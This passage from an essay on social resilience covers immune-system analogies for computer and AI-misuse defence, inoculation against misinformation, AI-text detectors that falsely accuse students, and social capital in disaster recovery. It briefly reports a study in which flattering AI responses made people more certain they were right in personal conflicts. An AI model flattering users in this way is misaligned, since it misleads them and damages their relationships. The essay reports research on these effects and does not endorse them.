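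That baseline is hard to estimate, but Glasswing could help because Anthropic has confirmed more flaws than it can report at once. Where several projects have equally urgent flaws, Anthropic could choose at random which to help first, and researchers could compare later break-ins among the projects' users. This would test whether finding flaws before attackers do makes people safer. To test antifragility itself, researchers would have to compare organisations attacked in bursts with similar ones that faced the same total number of attacks spread evenly over the year.

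## The immune system as a model for social defence

A vaccine exposes the body to a harmless form of a germ, or part of one, so that the body can respond faster to the real germ. Since the 1990s computer scientists have tried to build defences that learn in a similar way. Some writers now propose an "immune system" for societies that face the misuse of AI, though most of them borrow only part of how immunity works.

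### How a body defends itself

Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, describe the vertebrate immune system as a set of layers. Skin keeps most germs out, and the body's acidity and temperature make it hard for many that get in to survive. The innate immune system responds next, often within hours. Its scavenger cells swallow debris and germs, and they recognise features that many germs share, so they don't need previous exposure to a particular germ.

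The adaptive immune system is more specific, but takes days to respond to a new germ. Its white blood cells, called lymphocytes, have receptors that bind to particular molecular shapes. The body has far too few genes to encode every receptor separately, so developing lymphocytes shuffle pieces of a few genes at random, which produces an enormous variety of receptors. When a germ arrives, the few cells that fit it multiply. In the B cells, which make antibodies, the copies also mutate, and those that bind best multiply again. This random variation and selection can produce a close match to a germ that the body has never encountered. Some of these cells survive as memory cells, and may defeat a second infection before the person notices any symptoms.

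Random receptors sometimes fit the body's own molecules. In an organ called the thymus, the body destroys most young T cells, another kind of lymphocyte, that bind strongly to its own proteins. Regulatory T cells restrain those that escape. Immunologists call this restraint "tolerance". When it fails, the immune system may attack the body, as in type 1 diabetes.

### Telling self from non-self in a computer

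Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, adapted the test that T cells undergo in the thymus to detect changes to computer files. In their method, negative selection, a program generates random strings, discards any that match the protected data ("self"), and keeps the rest as detectors. If the data later match a detector, they have been changed.

One of their examples protects the 16 digits 1011011100110000, cut into four strings: 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. Two strings match if they agree in at least two neighbouring positions. The program first tries 1000 and discards it because it agrees with 0000 in the last three positions. It also discards 1100, which agrees with 0000 in the last two. But 1101 matches none of the four strings, so it becomes a detector. If a virus then changes 0000 to 0001, the new string agrees with 1101 in the last two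 positions and sets off the alarm.

In this small example, 1101 is the only valid detector among the 16 possible strings. It detects eight of the 12 strings that are foreign to the protected data. The other four, such as 0010, can never be detected, because every string that would detect them also matches the protected data.

The method can detect a virus that no one has seen before, and each computer can have its own detectors. If ten computers each have an independent 20% chance of detecting a virus, the chance that at least one does is 89%.

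The difficulty is finding the detectors. In one test, Forrest and colleagues protected 128 strings of 32 digits, or half a kilobyte, with 46 detectors. These caught a random change 84% of the time, but the program had to try about 35,000 candidates to find them. The expected number of candidates is

N = −ln(m) / [p(1 − p)^S]

where m is the acceptable chance of missing a change (here 10%), p is the chance that two random strings match (about 5%), and S is the number of protected strings. Because S is an exponent, protecting 256 strings would take about 25 million candidates and protecting 512 would take about 13 trillion, all for two kilobytes of data. A stricter matching rule avoids this explosion, but then the program needs more detectors and each check takes longer.

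### Unfamiliar does not mean hostile

These problems appeared in real networks. Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, found "a severe scaling problem" with network traffic, and suggested using the method only to filter out bad detectors generated by another process. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, tested a version that works with measurements instead of strings. It needed examples of both normal and abnormal data to be accurate, while a standard statistical method needed only normal examples.

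Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor showed in 2011 that a program can get the same result on strings without generating the detectors one by one, which removes the exponential growth in computation. But unfamiliar activity is often harmless, and faster computation does not solve this problem, which *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008) calls perhaps the method's inevitable limit. A company installs new software and hires new people all the time, and each change can set off an alarm. *Artificial Immune Systems* (2010) adds that the basic algorithm learns what is normal only once, and judges it suitable only for small problems where what is normal rarely changes.

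Researchers have kept using negative selection for narrower jobs. *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the last decade* (2021) cites studies on fault diagnosis in oil pumps and on spam detection. The broader practice of looking for departures from normal has become routine, mostly with other methods. Banks, for example, use it to flag suspicious payments within milliseconds.

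Somayaji and colleagues warned that when a system keeps updating its definition of normal, malicious users could train it to accept harmful activity. For example, a fraudster might raise the payments from a stolen account by a few dollars a day until the bank's software treats a $10,000 transfer as ordinary.

### Proposals for a wider immune system

IBM researchers borrowed a different part of the biology, the specific response to a new germ. *An immune system for cyberspace* (Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer, 1997) describes a system that senses an unknown computer virus and within minutes works out and distributes a way to detect and remove it. By 1999 the security company Symantec was selling a "Digital Immune System" built partly on IBM's virus analysis, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Symantec Releases Digital Immune System* (1999).

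The US government took up the comparison in *Enabling Distributed Security in Cyberspace* (2011), a discussion paper from NPPD, the part of the Department of Homeland Security then responsible for cybersecurity. The paper described computers that would warn one another of an infection and stop accepting messages from the infected machine. It argued for automating these responses because attacks can spread quickly. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, made more than 90% of its infections within ten minutes.

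*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) extends the idea to the misuse of AI, proposing a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and contain anything that departs from it. One model might watch a power grid, another check orders for synthetic DNA, and a third look for coordinated fake accounts. On a smaller scale, *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes layers of immunity inside individual AI agents.

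Together these writers have given nearly every part of the immune system a counterpart:

| In the body | Proposed counterpart | Who draws the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Skin and other barriers | Passwords, access controls, isolated test environments | Somayaji and colleagues; Shen and colleagues |
| Fast general response | AI that spots and blocks unusual activity | Nouri |
| Slower specific response | Analysis of a new attack, then a cure for it | Kephart and colleagues |
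| Memory | Shared records of threats and good practice | NPPD |
| Tolerance of self | Checks against false alarms | Somayaji and colleagues; Shen and colleagues |

Others propose similar defences without using the immune metaphor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests searching wastewater for any genetic sequence that is multiplying roughly exponentially. Like the innate immune system, this method could detect a new disease before anyone had identified it.

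The comparison is loosest for memory. *The Cyber Immune System* (2025) recommends training defensive AI on records of past attacks, much as immune cells remember infections. But a memory cell responds to a germ by itself, whereas an incident record has no effect until somebody reads it and changes a defence. Organisations also have reasons to keep their failures private.

### Inoculating people against manipulation

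The best-tested social version of immunity acts on people rather than computers. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion as they do to disease. An inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weak example of a misleading argument and explains why it is wrong.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested inoculation against manipulation techniques instead of particular falsehoods. Working with Google's Jigsaw unit, they made five 90-second cartoons, each about one technique, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options. In six experiments, they randomly assigned 6,464 Americans to watch either a cartoon or a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media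 posts, some manipulative and some neutral.

The cartoons improved people's ability to tell the two kinds of post apart by between 0.28 and 0.68 standard deviations. At the top of that range, the average viewer did better than about 75% of the comparison group. The cartoons had a smaller effect on which posts people said they would share, and for two of the five cartoons this effect was not statistically significant.

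The researchers then ran two of the cartoons as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers saw a single headline and had to name the technique it used. Across 22,632 responses, viewers did about 5% better than a comparison group. The standardised effect was 0.09, just under the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worth having. An effect of 0.09 corresponds to a rise from 50% correct answers to about 54.5%. At five cents a view, each additional correct answer cost roughly $1.10, which is cheap if the improvement lasts and changes what people do, but the YouTube test measured neither. People could also skip the advertisement, so those who watched may have been more attentive to begin with.

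Later work suggests that the effect fades but reminders help. In 2025 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with nearly 12,000 people. The effects of texts and videos could last a month, while those of games seemed to fade faster.

Critics also suspect that inoculation makes people distrust everything. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation games and found that players became more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true from false. The cartoons did better on this point, since the laboratory tests included neutral posts. But every headline in the YouTube test was manipulative, so a viewer who had only become more suspicious would also have scored higher.

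AI-made video may be harder to resist. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes (AI-generated videos of events that never happened) in which someone confessed to wrongdoing. Some participants who had read a warning that the video was fake, and believed the warning, still let the confession influence their judgement of the person's guilt. The study tested only a warning, not training or a refutation, but it suggests that people can recognise a fake and still be swayed by it.

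### Herd protection and chosen victims

Vaccination also protects people who have not had the vaccine, because a germ that meets too many immune people dies out. Let R be the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune, each case infects R(1 − v) others on average. An outbreak shrinks when this is below one, so the threshold is

v = 1 − 1/R

If each case infects four people, the threshold is 75%.

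The formula assumes that immunity is complete and that people mix at random, but inoculation against manipulation is far from complete. Suppose each person who believes a false story convinces four others, and a video makes everybody 5% less likely to believe it. R falls from 4 to 3.8. The story keeps spreading, and in the fifth round it convinces about 790 new people instead of 1,024.

Herd protection fails when an attacker can pick out the unprotected. Suppose three quarters of a bank's elderly customers have learned to ring their grandchildren back before sending bail money. A criminal who calls 1,000 of them at random reaches about 250 who haven't learned this. If an AI system can identify such people from what they post online, the criminal may make all 1,000 calls to them. Other customers' caution does not shield them, because a phone fraud does not have to pass through one victim to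 reach the next. That caution may still help indirectly by making random calls less profitable.

Computer worms do spread from machine to machine, so herd protection is more relevant to them. NPPD cites simulations in which automatic defence could work with only 30% to 35% of devices taking part. The participating devices would also cut off infected neighbours, which vaccinated people do not do.

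### What a society cannot copy

A body's cells nearly all carry the same genes and survive or die together, so the immune system serves essentially one purpose. Somayaji and colleagues considered this a serious limit of the analogy even for computers, whose owners also want to keep secrets and hold users accountable. Members of a society disagree about much more, including what counts as a threat. An AI model that flags coordinated accounts might find a foreign influence campaign or a group of tenants organising against their landlord, and which of them it should block is a political question.

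Bodies also sacrifice their own cells. Somayaji and colleagues considered a design that would isolate or shut down any computer that behaved oddly, but noted that this requires most of the computers to be interchangeable. The approach is harder to apply to a society, because a town's only hospital has no substitute and people have rights that cells lack.

Populations have also often gained resistance because the members without it died. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. Within about seven years, a strain that had killed some 90% of infected wild rabbits was killing only about a quarter, because the survivors had passed on their resistance. The species recovered, but hardly anyone would accept such deaths as a way to prepare people for AI.

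AI also weakens one of the principles that Somayaji and colleagues wanted to copy. Immune cells identify other cells without a secret password, using the protein fragments that those cells display and that reflect what is going on inside them. People also recognise one another by outward signs such as the voice, but an impostor can now easily imitate these with voice cloning. A grandmother may be safer if she and her family agree on a secret word in advance.

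### When defences attack the innocent

The social equivalent of autoimmunity is a defence that harms the people it is supposed to protect. Software meant to detect AI-written text has harmed honest students in this way. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they rarely misclassified essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable.

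Some newer detectors make far fewer mistakes, but even a low error rate affects many people. Vanderbilt University switched off one detector in 2023 after calculating that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false accusations among the 75,000 papers its students had submitted the year before. At that rate, a student who submits 40 honest papers during a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false accusation if the errors were independent, but they probably are not, because a student whose style triggers the software once is likely to trigger it again.

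Shen and colleagues propose an "Autoimmunity Rate" for AI agents, which measures how often a defence intervenes when nothing is wrong. Universities, banks and benefits offices could likewise publish how often they wrongly accuse or block people, broken down by group so that a low average does not hide a high rate among foreign students, for example.

Waiting for several alarms before acting can lower the rate of false ones. In NPPD's scheme, computers act only after a set number of independent devices have reported an infection. Suppose ten devices watch each computer, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a healthy one. If a single report is enough to disconnect it, a healthy computer has a 40% chance of being disconnected. Requiring three reports lowers this to about 1%. If a computer is infected and each device has a 60% chance of detecting it, three or more will still report it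 99% of the time. But if all ten run the same faulty software, they may all be wrong together. Similarly, running an essay through three similar detectors may be little better than using one.

The body's two forms of tolerance suggest two further safeguards. Before buying a detector, a university can test it on essays that students are known to have written themselves, including some by students writing in a second language. This corresponds to the test in the thymus, and it too will miss some errors. The university therefore also needs a counterpart to the regulatory T cells, such as a hearing where a student can show her notes and drafts before anyone decides on a penalty.

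## Social capital and community recovery after disasters

After a disaster, relatives and neighbours are often the first to help. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich learned this in August 2005, when he and his family fled Hurricane Katrina six weeks after moving to New Orleans. They had no insurance, and the federal emergency agency, FEMA, gave them essentially nothing until the following March. In an interview, *Social capital and community resilience* (Heinberg, 2026), he recalls that friends, relatives and even strangers helped them most. He has since studied social capital, meaning the ties, trust and norms through which people help each other and reach institutions.

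### Three kinds of tie

*A Janus-Faced Resource* (Aldrich, Page-Tan and Fraser, 2018) describes three types of social capital. Bonding ties connect people who are close or alike, such as relatives or members of the same church. Bridging ties connect people from different ethnic, religious or social groups. Linking ties connect ordinary people to those with power over them, such as officials.

Suppose the river floods the town in the valley again. A woman's sister takes her in (bonding), a colleague from another part of town lends her a truck (bridging), and a councillor she knows gets the power company to reconnect her street (linking). But if her sister lives next door, the flood may ruin both houses. Bonding ties are prone to this common-cause failure because people who are close or alike often live near one another.

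Aldrich (2012), in *Social Capital in Post Disaster Recovery*, suggests that social ties speed recovery in three ways. People with friends in a ruined neighbourhood are more likely to return and fight for it than to start again elsewhere. Neighbours lend tools, fuel and beds while shops and hotels are shut. People who trust one another also find it easier to act together. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, the city offered to clear the debris from apartment blocks if all the owners agreed, but some owners could not take full advantage of the offer. If a block has 40 owners and each independently has a 95% chance of signing, the chance that all sign is 13%, compared with 67% if each has a 99% chance.

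### Who came back

Aldrich tested whether social ties help communities recover, using data on about 225 neighbourhoods and villages in four disasters. He studied the oldest, the 1923 Tokyo earthquake, using police records to measure social capital by voter turnout and the number of political demonstrations. He then compared neighbourhoods with similar damage, wealth and education. Those with more demonstrations than average had a 2% higher rate of population return. Aldrich concludes in *Social, not physical, infrastructure* that social capital predicted population recovery better than damage or money did. But a population count includes newcomers, so it doesn't measure how many of the original residents came back.

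For Kobe he had data on only nine wards, too few for firm statistics. Another researcher, Yasui, compared two of the city's neighbourhoods, Mano and Mikura. Both had ageing residents and old wooden houses, but people in Mano had campaigned together against pollution for decades. When fires broke out after the earthquake and the hydrants lost pressure, Mano's residents lined up and passed buckets of water, while people in Mikura watched their homes burn. Mano later regained much more of its population than Mikura did.

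After the 2004 tsunami, Aldrich studied about 60 villages in Tamil Nadu, in southeast India, and surveyed 1,600 people. Survivors with ties to charities and to authorities outside their village received roughly twice as much aid as those who could turn only to the government. Families with only bonding ties stayed in shelters longer.

In the New Orleans neighbourhood of Village de L'Est, over 90% of Vietnamese American residents had returned by spring 2007, but fewer than 50% of African American residents had. Leaders of a Vietnamese Catholic church had driven to shelters in three states to find parishioners and organise their return. Comparing residents of the same neighbourhood rules out differences between neighbourhoods as an explanation, but the two groups may have differed in savings or home ownership as well as in social ties.

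### Who survived

Social ties may also save lives during a disaster. Aldrich and Sawada (2015), in *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami*, examined 133 Japanese municipalities hit by the 2011 tsunami, where death rates ranged from zero to 10% of residents. Wave height, social capital and support for the long-ruling Liberal Democratic Party strongly influenced mortality. Aldrich says seawall height had little or no effect. Survivors told the researchers they had often left only because a neighbour or friend urged them to.

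Ye and Aldrich (2019) used finer, neighbourhood-level data and found the effect only among people over 65, and not in wealthier, better-educated communities. This makes the explanation more convincing, because younger people can usually reach high ground without help. A town should therefore not expect the same benefit for everyone, or rely on neighbours instead of an ambulance service.

The best-known study of isolation in a disaster is *Heat Wave* (2002), by the sociologist Eric Klinenberg. About 739 more people than normal died in Chicago during a heat wave in July 1995. Klinenberg compared two poor, adjacent neighbourhoods, North Lawndale, which had 40 deaths per 100,000 residents, and South Lawndale, which had fewer than four. He argued that busy shops drew older people out of their homes in South Lawndale, while empty buildings and fear of crime kept them indoors in North Lawndale.

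Those rates represent only 19 deaths in one neighbourhood and three in the other. Another sociologist, Mitchell Duneier, objected that the character of a neighbourhood cannot show why particular people in it died, and Klinenberg disputed this criticism. In 2006 Christopher Browning and colleagues tested Klinenberg's idea across Chicago. Neighbourhoods with declining businesses had more heat deaths, as he had argued, but contact and trust between neighbours made no measurable difference. Evidence on individuals is stronger. Jan Semenza and colleagues compared 339 people who died with similar people living nearby and found that living alone roughly doubled the odds of death.

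### What the comparisons can show

Researchers have to compare places that already differ in their social ties, because they cannot assign those ties at random. Something else may therefore explain both the ties and the recovery.

Suppose 80% of homeowners and 40% of renters return after a flood, regardless of their social ties. A neighbourhood where three quarters of households own their homes will regain 70% of its households, and one where a quarter do will regain 50%. If homeowners also vote more, turnout will seem to explain a difference of 20 percentage points that it did not cause. Matching similar neighbourhoods, as Aldrich did for Tokyo, corrects only for recorded differences, and an unrecorded one could easily account for an effect of 2%.

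The measures of social capital also vary, and a neighbourhood could do well on one and badly on another. Aldrich used turnout and demonstrations for Tokyo, while the tsunami study used crime rates as a stand-in. *Associations between hurricane stressors, social capital, and climate anxiety* surveyed people who had experienced Hurricanes Helene and Milton and asked whether they had someone to turn to for help.

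Following the same people over time is a better design because it lets researchers compare people's lives before and after a disaster. The Australian Red Cross (2024) used a survey that has tracked about 17,000 Australians for more than two decades, but still found a significant need for more quantitative evidence.

Reviews of the research do not settle how much social ties help after disasters. Zhao, Hui and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies in *How does social capital facilitate community disaster resilience?* and identified five ways social capital helps, including collective action and the spread of information. But they left out studies that examined only its negative effects, so their review cannot show how the benefits compare with the harms. Noel, Cork and White (2018) reviewed research on social capital and mental health after disasters and conflicts, and found that most of the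 evidence was cross-sectional. Such studies measure people only once, so they cannot easily show whether strong ties protect people's mental health or whether healthier people keep more ties.

### Ties that shut people out

Some groups recover faster by pushing burdens onto others. After Katrina, well-connected neighbourhoods in New Orleans used their influence to keep out FEMA's temporary housing trailers. Residents agreed that the city needed trailers but did not want them nearby, and the search for other sites slowed recovery across the city.

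This can make ties look more useful than they are. Suppose two equal districts would each recover in 20 months if they shared the trailers. The better-connected one refuses them and recovers in 18 months, while the other takes 24. A researcher comparing the two would conclude that ties cut recovery time by six months, even though the refusal raised the average from 20 months to 21.

In Tamil Nadu, caste councils helped their own members recover but shut other people out of aid. After the Tokyo earthquake, rumours and loyalty within neighbourhoods contributed to mob violence that killed Korean residents. Aldrich and colleagues therefore recommend investing in bridging and linking ties, which are harder to create. But linking ties can also be unfair, since influence with officials kept the trailers out.

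### Fear of panic

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who began studying panic in the 1950s, found that people in danger rarely flee without regard for others and that looting is uncommon after natural disasters. Exceptions include the widespread looting on the Caribbean island of St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Schneier's *Elite Panic* quotes the writer Rebecca Solnit as saying that the leading disaster sociologists came away with "enormous confidence in human nature". Officials, however, often expect the public to panic and loot.

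Clarke and Chess (2008) argue in *Elites and Panic* that people in authority may fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves, though they call their argument "evocative, not definitive". During Katrina, the mayor of New Orleans ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop rescuing people and go after looters. Many of the most lurid reports of violence later proved false.

The finding is a reason to warn people promptly about a new AI-assisted fraud, but crowds can still do damage. Depositors who rush to withdraw savings from a failing bank may be acting sensibly, but they can cause it to collapse.

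### An oil spill and its lawsuits

Natural disasters often produce a "therapeutic" community, in which neighbours and officials help generously. In *Contamination, Corrosion and the Social Order*, Freudenburg (1997) argued that technological disasters, such as chemical leaks, tend to drive people apart, and he called the result a corrosive community. People may disagree about whether they have been harmed. Lawyers trying to limit their clients' liability end up blaming victims and dividing the town. People also lose faith in the institutions that should have protected them.

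The main evidence comes from Cordova, an Alaskan fishing town of about 2,350 people. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled at least 11 million gallons of oil into waters where the townspeople fished. A jury awarded $5.2 billion in punitive damages in 1994, but Exxon kept appealing, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million.

*Long-Term Community Impacts of the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Picou and Martin, 2007) reports on a survey of 372 Cordova residents 17 years after the spill. About 64% of those who answered the question thought the community had become more fragmented. On a stress scale from 0 to 35, people suing Exxon averaged 16.2 and other residents 11.3. Yet 94% still called Cordova a good place to raise children, and most gave their friends and relatives the highest possible trust rating. They had lost trust mainly in institutions,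 and 40% said they did not trust the federal government at all.

Picou, Marshall and Gill (2004), in *Disaster, Litigation, And The Corrosive Community*, conclude that litigation prevents timely recovery. But the people who sued may have been those the spill hurt most. In 1991, three years before the trial, litigants already scored 5.4 points higher for stress than their neighbours. The gap grew to 7.8 points by 2000, which suggests that the long case worsened the distress but did not cause all of it.

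### Is the cause or the claims process to blame?

One objection is that nature and technology are hard to separate. Katrina was a hurricane, but most of New Orleans flooded because levees built by people failed. Park and Miller, in *The Social Ecology of Hurricane Katrina*, argue that the two are becoming harder to distinguish.

The evidence on stress is also mixed. *Cognitive and Psychological Reactions of the General Population* reports that three months after the 2011 disaster in Japan, the earthquake and tsunami were causing more post-traumatic stress than the nuclear accident. Freudenburg could still be right, because technological disasters may do more of their damage later. But *Health-related quality of life and mental health* found no effect of the *Prestige* oil spill in Spain on mental health when it compared people by individual exposure.

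*Psychosocial impacts of post-disaster compensation processes* (Brooks, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) raises the most useful objection. It reviewed 66 studies, split fairly evenly between natural and human-caused disasters, and found that compensation could divide communities after both. People resented neighbours who received more for similar losses, and after oil spills they called some of them "spillionaires". The statistical evidence was mixed, and people with grievances may have been more likely to take part in the studies. Some communities also grew closer, so division is "perhaps not inevitable".

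How people settle claims therefore seems to matter at least as much as the cause of the disaster. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a fund offered individuals $5,000 quickly and with little paperwork if they gave up future claims. Claimants spoke well of this option, although it may be a bad bargain for someone whose losses are still growing.

### An outage, a fraud wave and missing jobs

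AI can cause several kinds of harm, and they are unlikely to affect communities in the same way. The conditions that seem to matter in earlier disasters give a rough prediction:

| Harm | Shared place and time | Visible to others | Dispute over cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day outage at a water utility | Yes | Yes | Little at first |
| Wave of voice-cloning fraud | No | Rarely | Over who should pay |
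| Fewer jobs for young workers | Partly | Mostly in statistics | Over how much AI contributed |

The water outage most resembles a natural disaster. If the taps run dry, everyone in the street knows it, and neighbours can carry water to people who cannot leave home. Conflict might follow if some customers receive compensation and others do not.

Victims of fraud may never find each other. In the earlier example, criminals cloned voices to defraud 200 of a bank's 100,000 elderly customers. If a victim knows 50 of the others, chosen at random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is also a victim. If only a quarter of victims tell anyone, her chance of hearing about another falls to about 2.5%. She may blame herself, while the bank, the phone company and the maker of the voice software each blame someone else. The fraud also exploits a bonding tie, because it works only if she loves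 her grandson enough to send the money.

Britain's Post Office scandal shows how hidden harm can isolate people. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices after faulty accounting software, which was not AI, showed money missing. Many believed they were the only ones with the problem, and some of their neighbours shunned them as thieves. Victims began to organise in 2009, and 555 of them later sued together and won a settlement. Here litigation brought scattered people together, whereas Freudenburg's work would lead one to expect it to drive people apart.

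Job loss may lead people to withdraw rather than unite or come into open conflict. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied unemployed residents of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose main factory had closed around 1930. The residents had far more free time, but library loans fell by about half and people became less active in clubs. They did all know that they were out of work because the factory had closed, whereas a graduate whom no firm hires in 2026 cannot tell whether AI, interest rates or her own application is responsible, and she has no obvious group of fellow victims to join.

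### Does AI weaken the ties themselves?

AI might also change how often people turn to one another before a disaster. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week experiment in which they randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. And because every group had a chatbot, the experiment could not show what would have happened without one.

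Myra Cheng and colleagues found clearer evidence of an effect in two experiments with 1,604 people, also reported in 2025. People who received flattering AI responses about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. If the same happens in disputes over compensation, neighbours who each ask a chatbot whether the other got too much may find it harder to make peace.

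Some mutual help has already declined online. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer strangers' questions for free, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Many programmers presumably got faster answers, but they had fewer occasions to help strangers. Advice about code is a narrow kind of help, and its decline does not show that people have become less willing to help their neighbours or ask them for help.

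Long-running surveys like the one the Australian Red Cross used could test this more directly. If researchers regularly asked people how much they use AI and how often they exchange favours with neighbours, they could see whether heavy AI use usually comes before or after people drift apart from their neighbours.

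## Political objections to resilience

Since about 2010, critics in politics and geography have distrusted resilience because officials who praise people for coping may be excusing whoever could have protected them. When neighbours rescue one another after a flood, for example, a government can use this as a reason to spend less on rescue. Many of these critics link resilience to neoliberalism, which Cretney associates with private property, individual responsibility and the dominance of the market. They make three separate objections, which may not all apply to the same policy: resilience policy shifts duties onto people in danger, restores unjust conditions, and hides who created the danger.

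### Shifting the duty to cope

Critics' first charge is responsibilization, which means making people answerable for a danger that others created or could reduce. Joseph (2016), in *Governing Through Failure and Denial*, finds this pattern in documents from the European Union, the World Bank and Britain's aid department. As he reads them, these institutions hold that the world is too complex for governments to predict or control, and that past interventions failed, so poorer states, communities and individuals must learn to adapt. Joseph accepts that this gives people some scope to act in their everyday lives, but thinks that in return they give up influence over the larger causes of their trouble. He had already argued in a 2013 article that resilience policy is ostensibly about systems but in practice stresses individual responsibility.

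Evans and Reid (2013) go further in *Dangerously exposed*, describing a resilient person who "must permanently struggle to accommodate itself to the world" and cannot conceive of changing it, which they call nihilistic. Chandler (2014), in *Beyond neoliberalism*, also treats resilience as a way of governing, but as a new one that grew out of ideas about complexity and altered neoliberal thinking.

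Some policy writing fits the charge. Global Dashboard's *The self-resilient society* presents a British pamphlet that describes citizens and communities, rather than centralised services, as the true source of resilience. But such language does not show that a duty has moved. Suppose a council with 20 rescue workers trains 100 volunteers. If it keeps all 20 workers, residents have more help than before. If it dismisses ten of them and the volunteers cannot do their work, residents may be worse off, even though the council can now list 110 rescuers. The council's strategy might read the same in both cases, so a critic would need to check its budget.

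### Restoring an unjust state

MacKinnon and Derickson (2012), in *From Resilience to Resourcefulness*, argue that the ecological idea becomes conservative when people apply it to society. They also argue that state agencies and experts define what resilience means for a place, and that a town's fortunes depend mainly on the wider capitalist economy, over which it has little control. A mill town can train its workers and support its shops, but it cannot stop the mill's owner from moving production abroad. MacKinnon and Derickson want community groups to foster "resourcefulness" instead, which they say includes money, skills, local knowledge and recognition from those in power.

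This argument holds only if the old arrangements were unjust and recovery will bring them back. Holling's work does not establish either premise, since a stable state in his sense can be good or bad. Anyone making the argument has to show both for each place.

### Describing a made hazard as weather

Walker and Cooper (2011), in *Genealogies of resilience*, see a similarity between Holling and the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. In the early 1970s both doubted that anyone could manage a complex system by predicting it. Holling concluded that foresters and fishery managers should keep their options open. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek attacked government management of the economy and forecasts of environmental limits to growth. Holling never cited Hayek, but he and his colleagues later extended the adaptive cycle from forests to economies and institutions. Walker and Cooper argue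 that treating crisis as a phase every system passes through makes the results of political decisions "seem as inescapable as the weather".

Critics of resilience point to the US *National Strategy for Homeland Security* of 2007, which told Americans to "accept a certain level of risk as a permanent condition". That statement is true, since no government can prevent every flood or attack, but it becomes an evasion when officials apply it to a risk that somebody could have reduced at a reasonable cost.

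Walker and Cooper also report a case that weakens their argument, because it shows that treating the economy as a complex system can support opposite policies. Hayek had used complexity to argue against regulation. After the 2007 financial crisis, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared banks to ecosystems and epidemics, and he and other central bankers used the comparison as a reason to reform how they regulated financial risk.

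In a related criticism, Muriel Cote and Andrea Nightingale argued in 2012 that researchers who applied ecological concepts to societies tended to study how well institutions functioned and to neglect the power and values behind them. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Who's got the power?* (2017) responds with a review of resilience research, which found that the research does cover power and conflict. But the review also found that the research is often vague about which outcomes are desirable, which supports an important part of the criticism.

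### New Orleans after 2005

Walker and Cooper write that the "regeneration" of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina selectively excluded poor African Americans. This is consistent with census figures, which show that the city lost about 37% of its Black residents and 19% of its white residents between 2000 and 2010. But that period includes five years before the storm, and the figures do not show why people left or stayed away.

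The rebuilding grants are more direct evidence that recovery can reproduce an old injustice. Louisiana's Road Home programme at first based each grant on the house's value before the storm or the cost of repairing it, whichever was lower. Suppose two families each faced $120,000 of repairs, but one house had been worth $200,000 and the other, of the same size in a Black neighbourhood with lower prices, $80,000. Before deductions for insurance, the first family could receive $120,000 and the second only $80,000, leaving it $40,000 short. The rule did not mention race, but it tied grants to house prices that had been unequal for decades. Black homeowners and housing groups sued, and in 2011 the authorities settled for about $62 million in further grants.

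In public housing, by contrast, officials harmed poor people by refusing to restore the old arrangement. Federal and city officials demolished four large complexes with about 4,500 homes, some of which had little structural damage. The mixed-income developments that replaced them had far fewer homes for the poorest tenants. Supporters said the old complexes had concentrated poverty and crime, but many tenants wanted to come home.

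The schools are harder to judge because the reforms helped pupils but harmed their teachers. The state took over most of the schools and handed them to independent operators, while the school board dismissed more than 7,000 employees, most of them Black. The economists Douglas Harris and Matthew Larsen later estimated that the reforms raised the high school graduation rate by 3 to 9 percentage points.

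The charge of naturalisation is strongest over the flood itself. The US Army Corps of Engineers had designed some of the failed flood walls badly, so calling the disaster a hurricane leaves out the Corps' part in causing it. In 2008 a federal judge severely criticised the Corps but ruled that a 1928 law protected it from lawsuits over the walls. Yet the federal government kept responsibility for protecting residents from the next storm, and spent about $14.5 billion on stronger defences. Many victims still bore losses that the government had helped cause.

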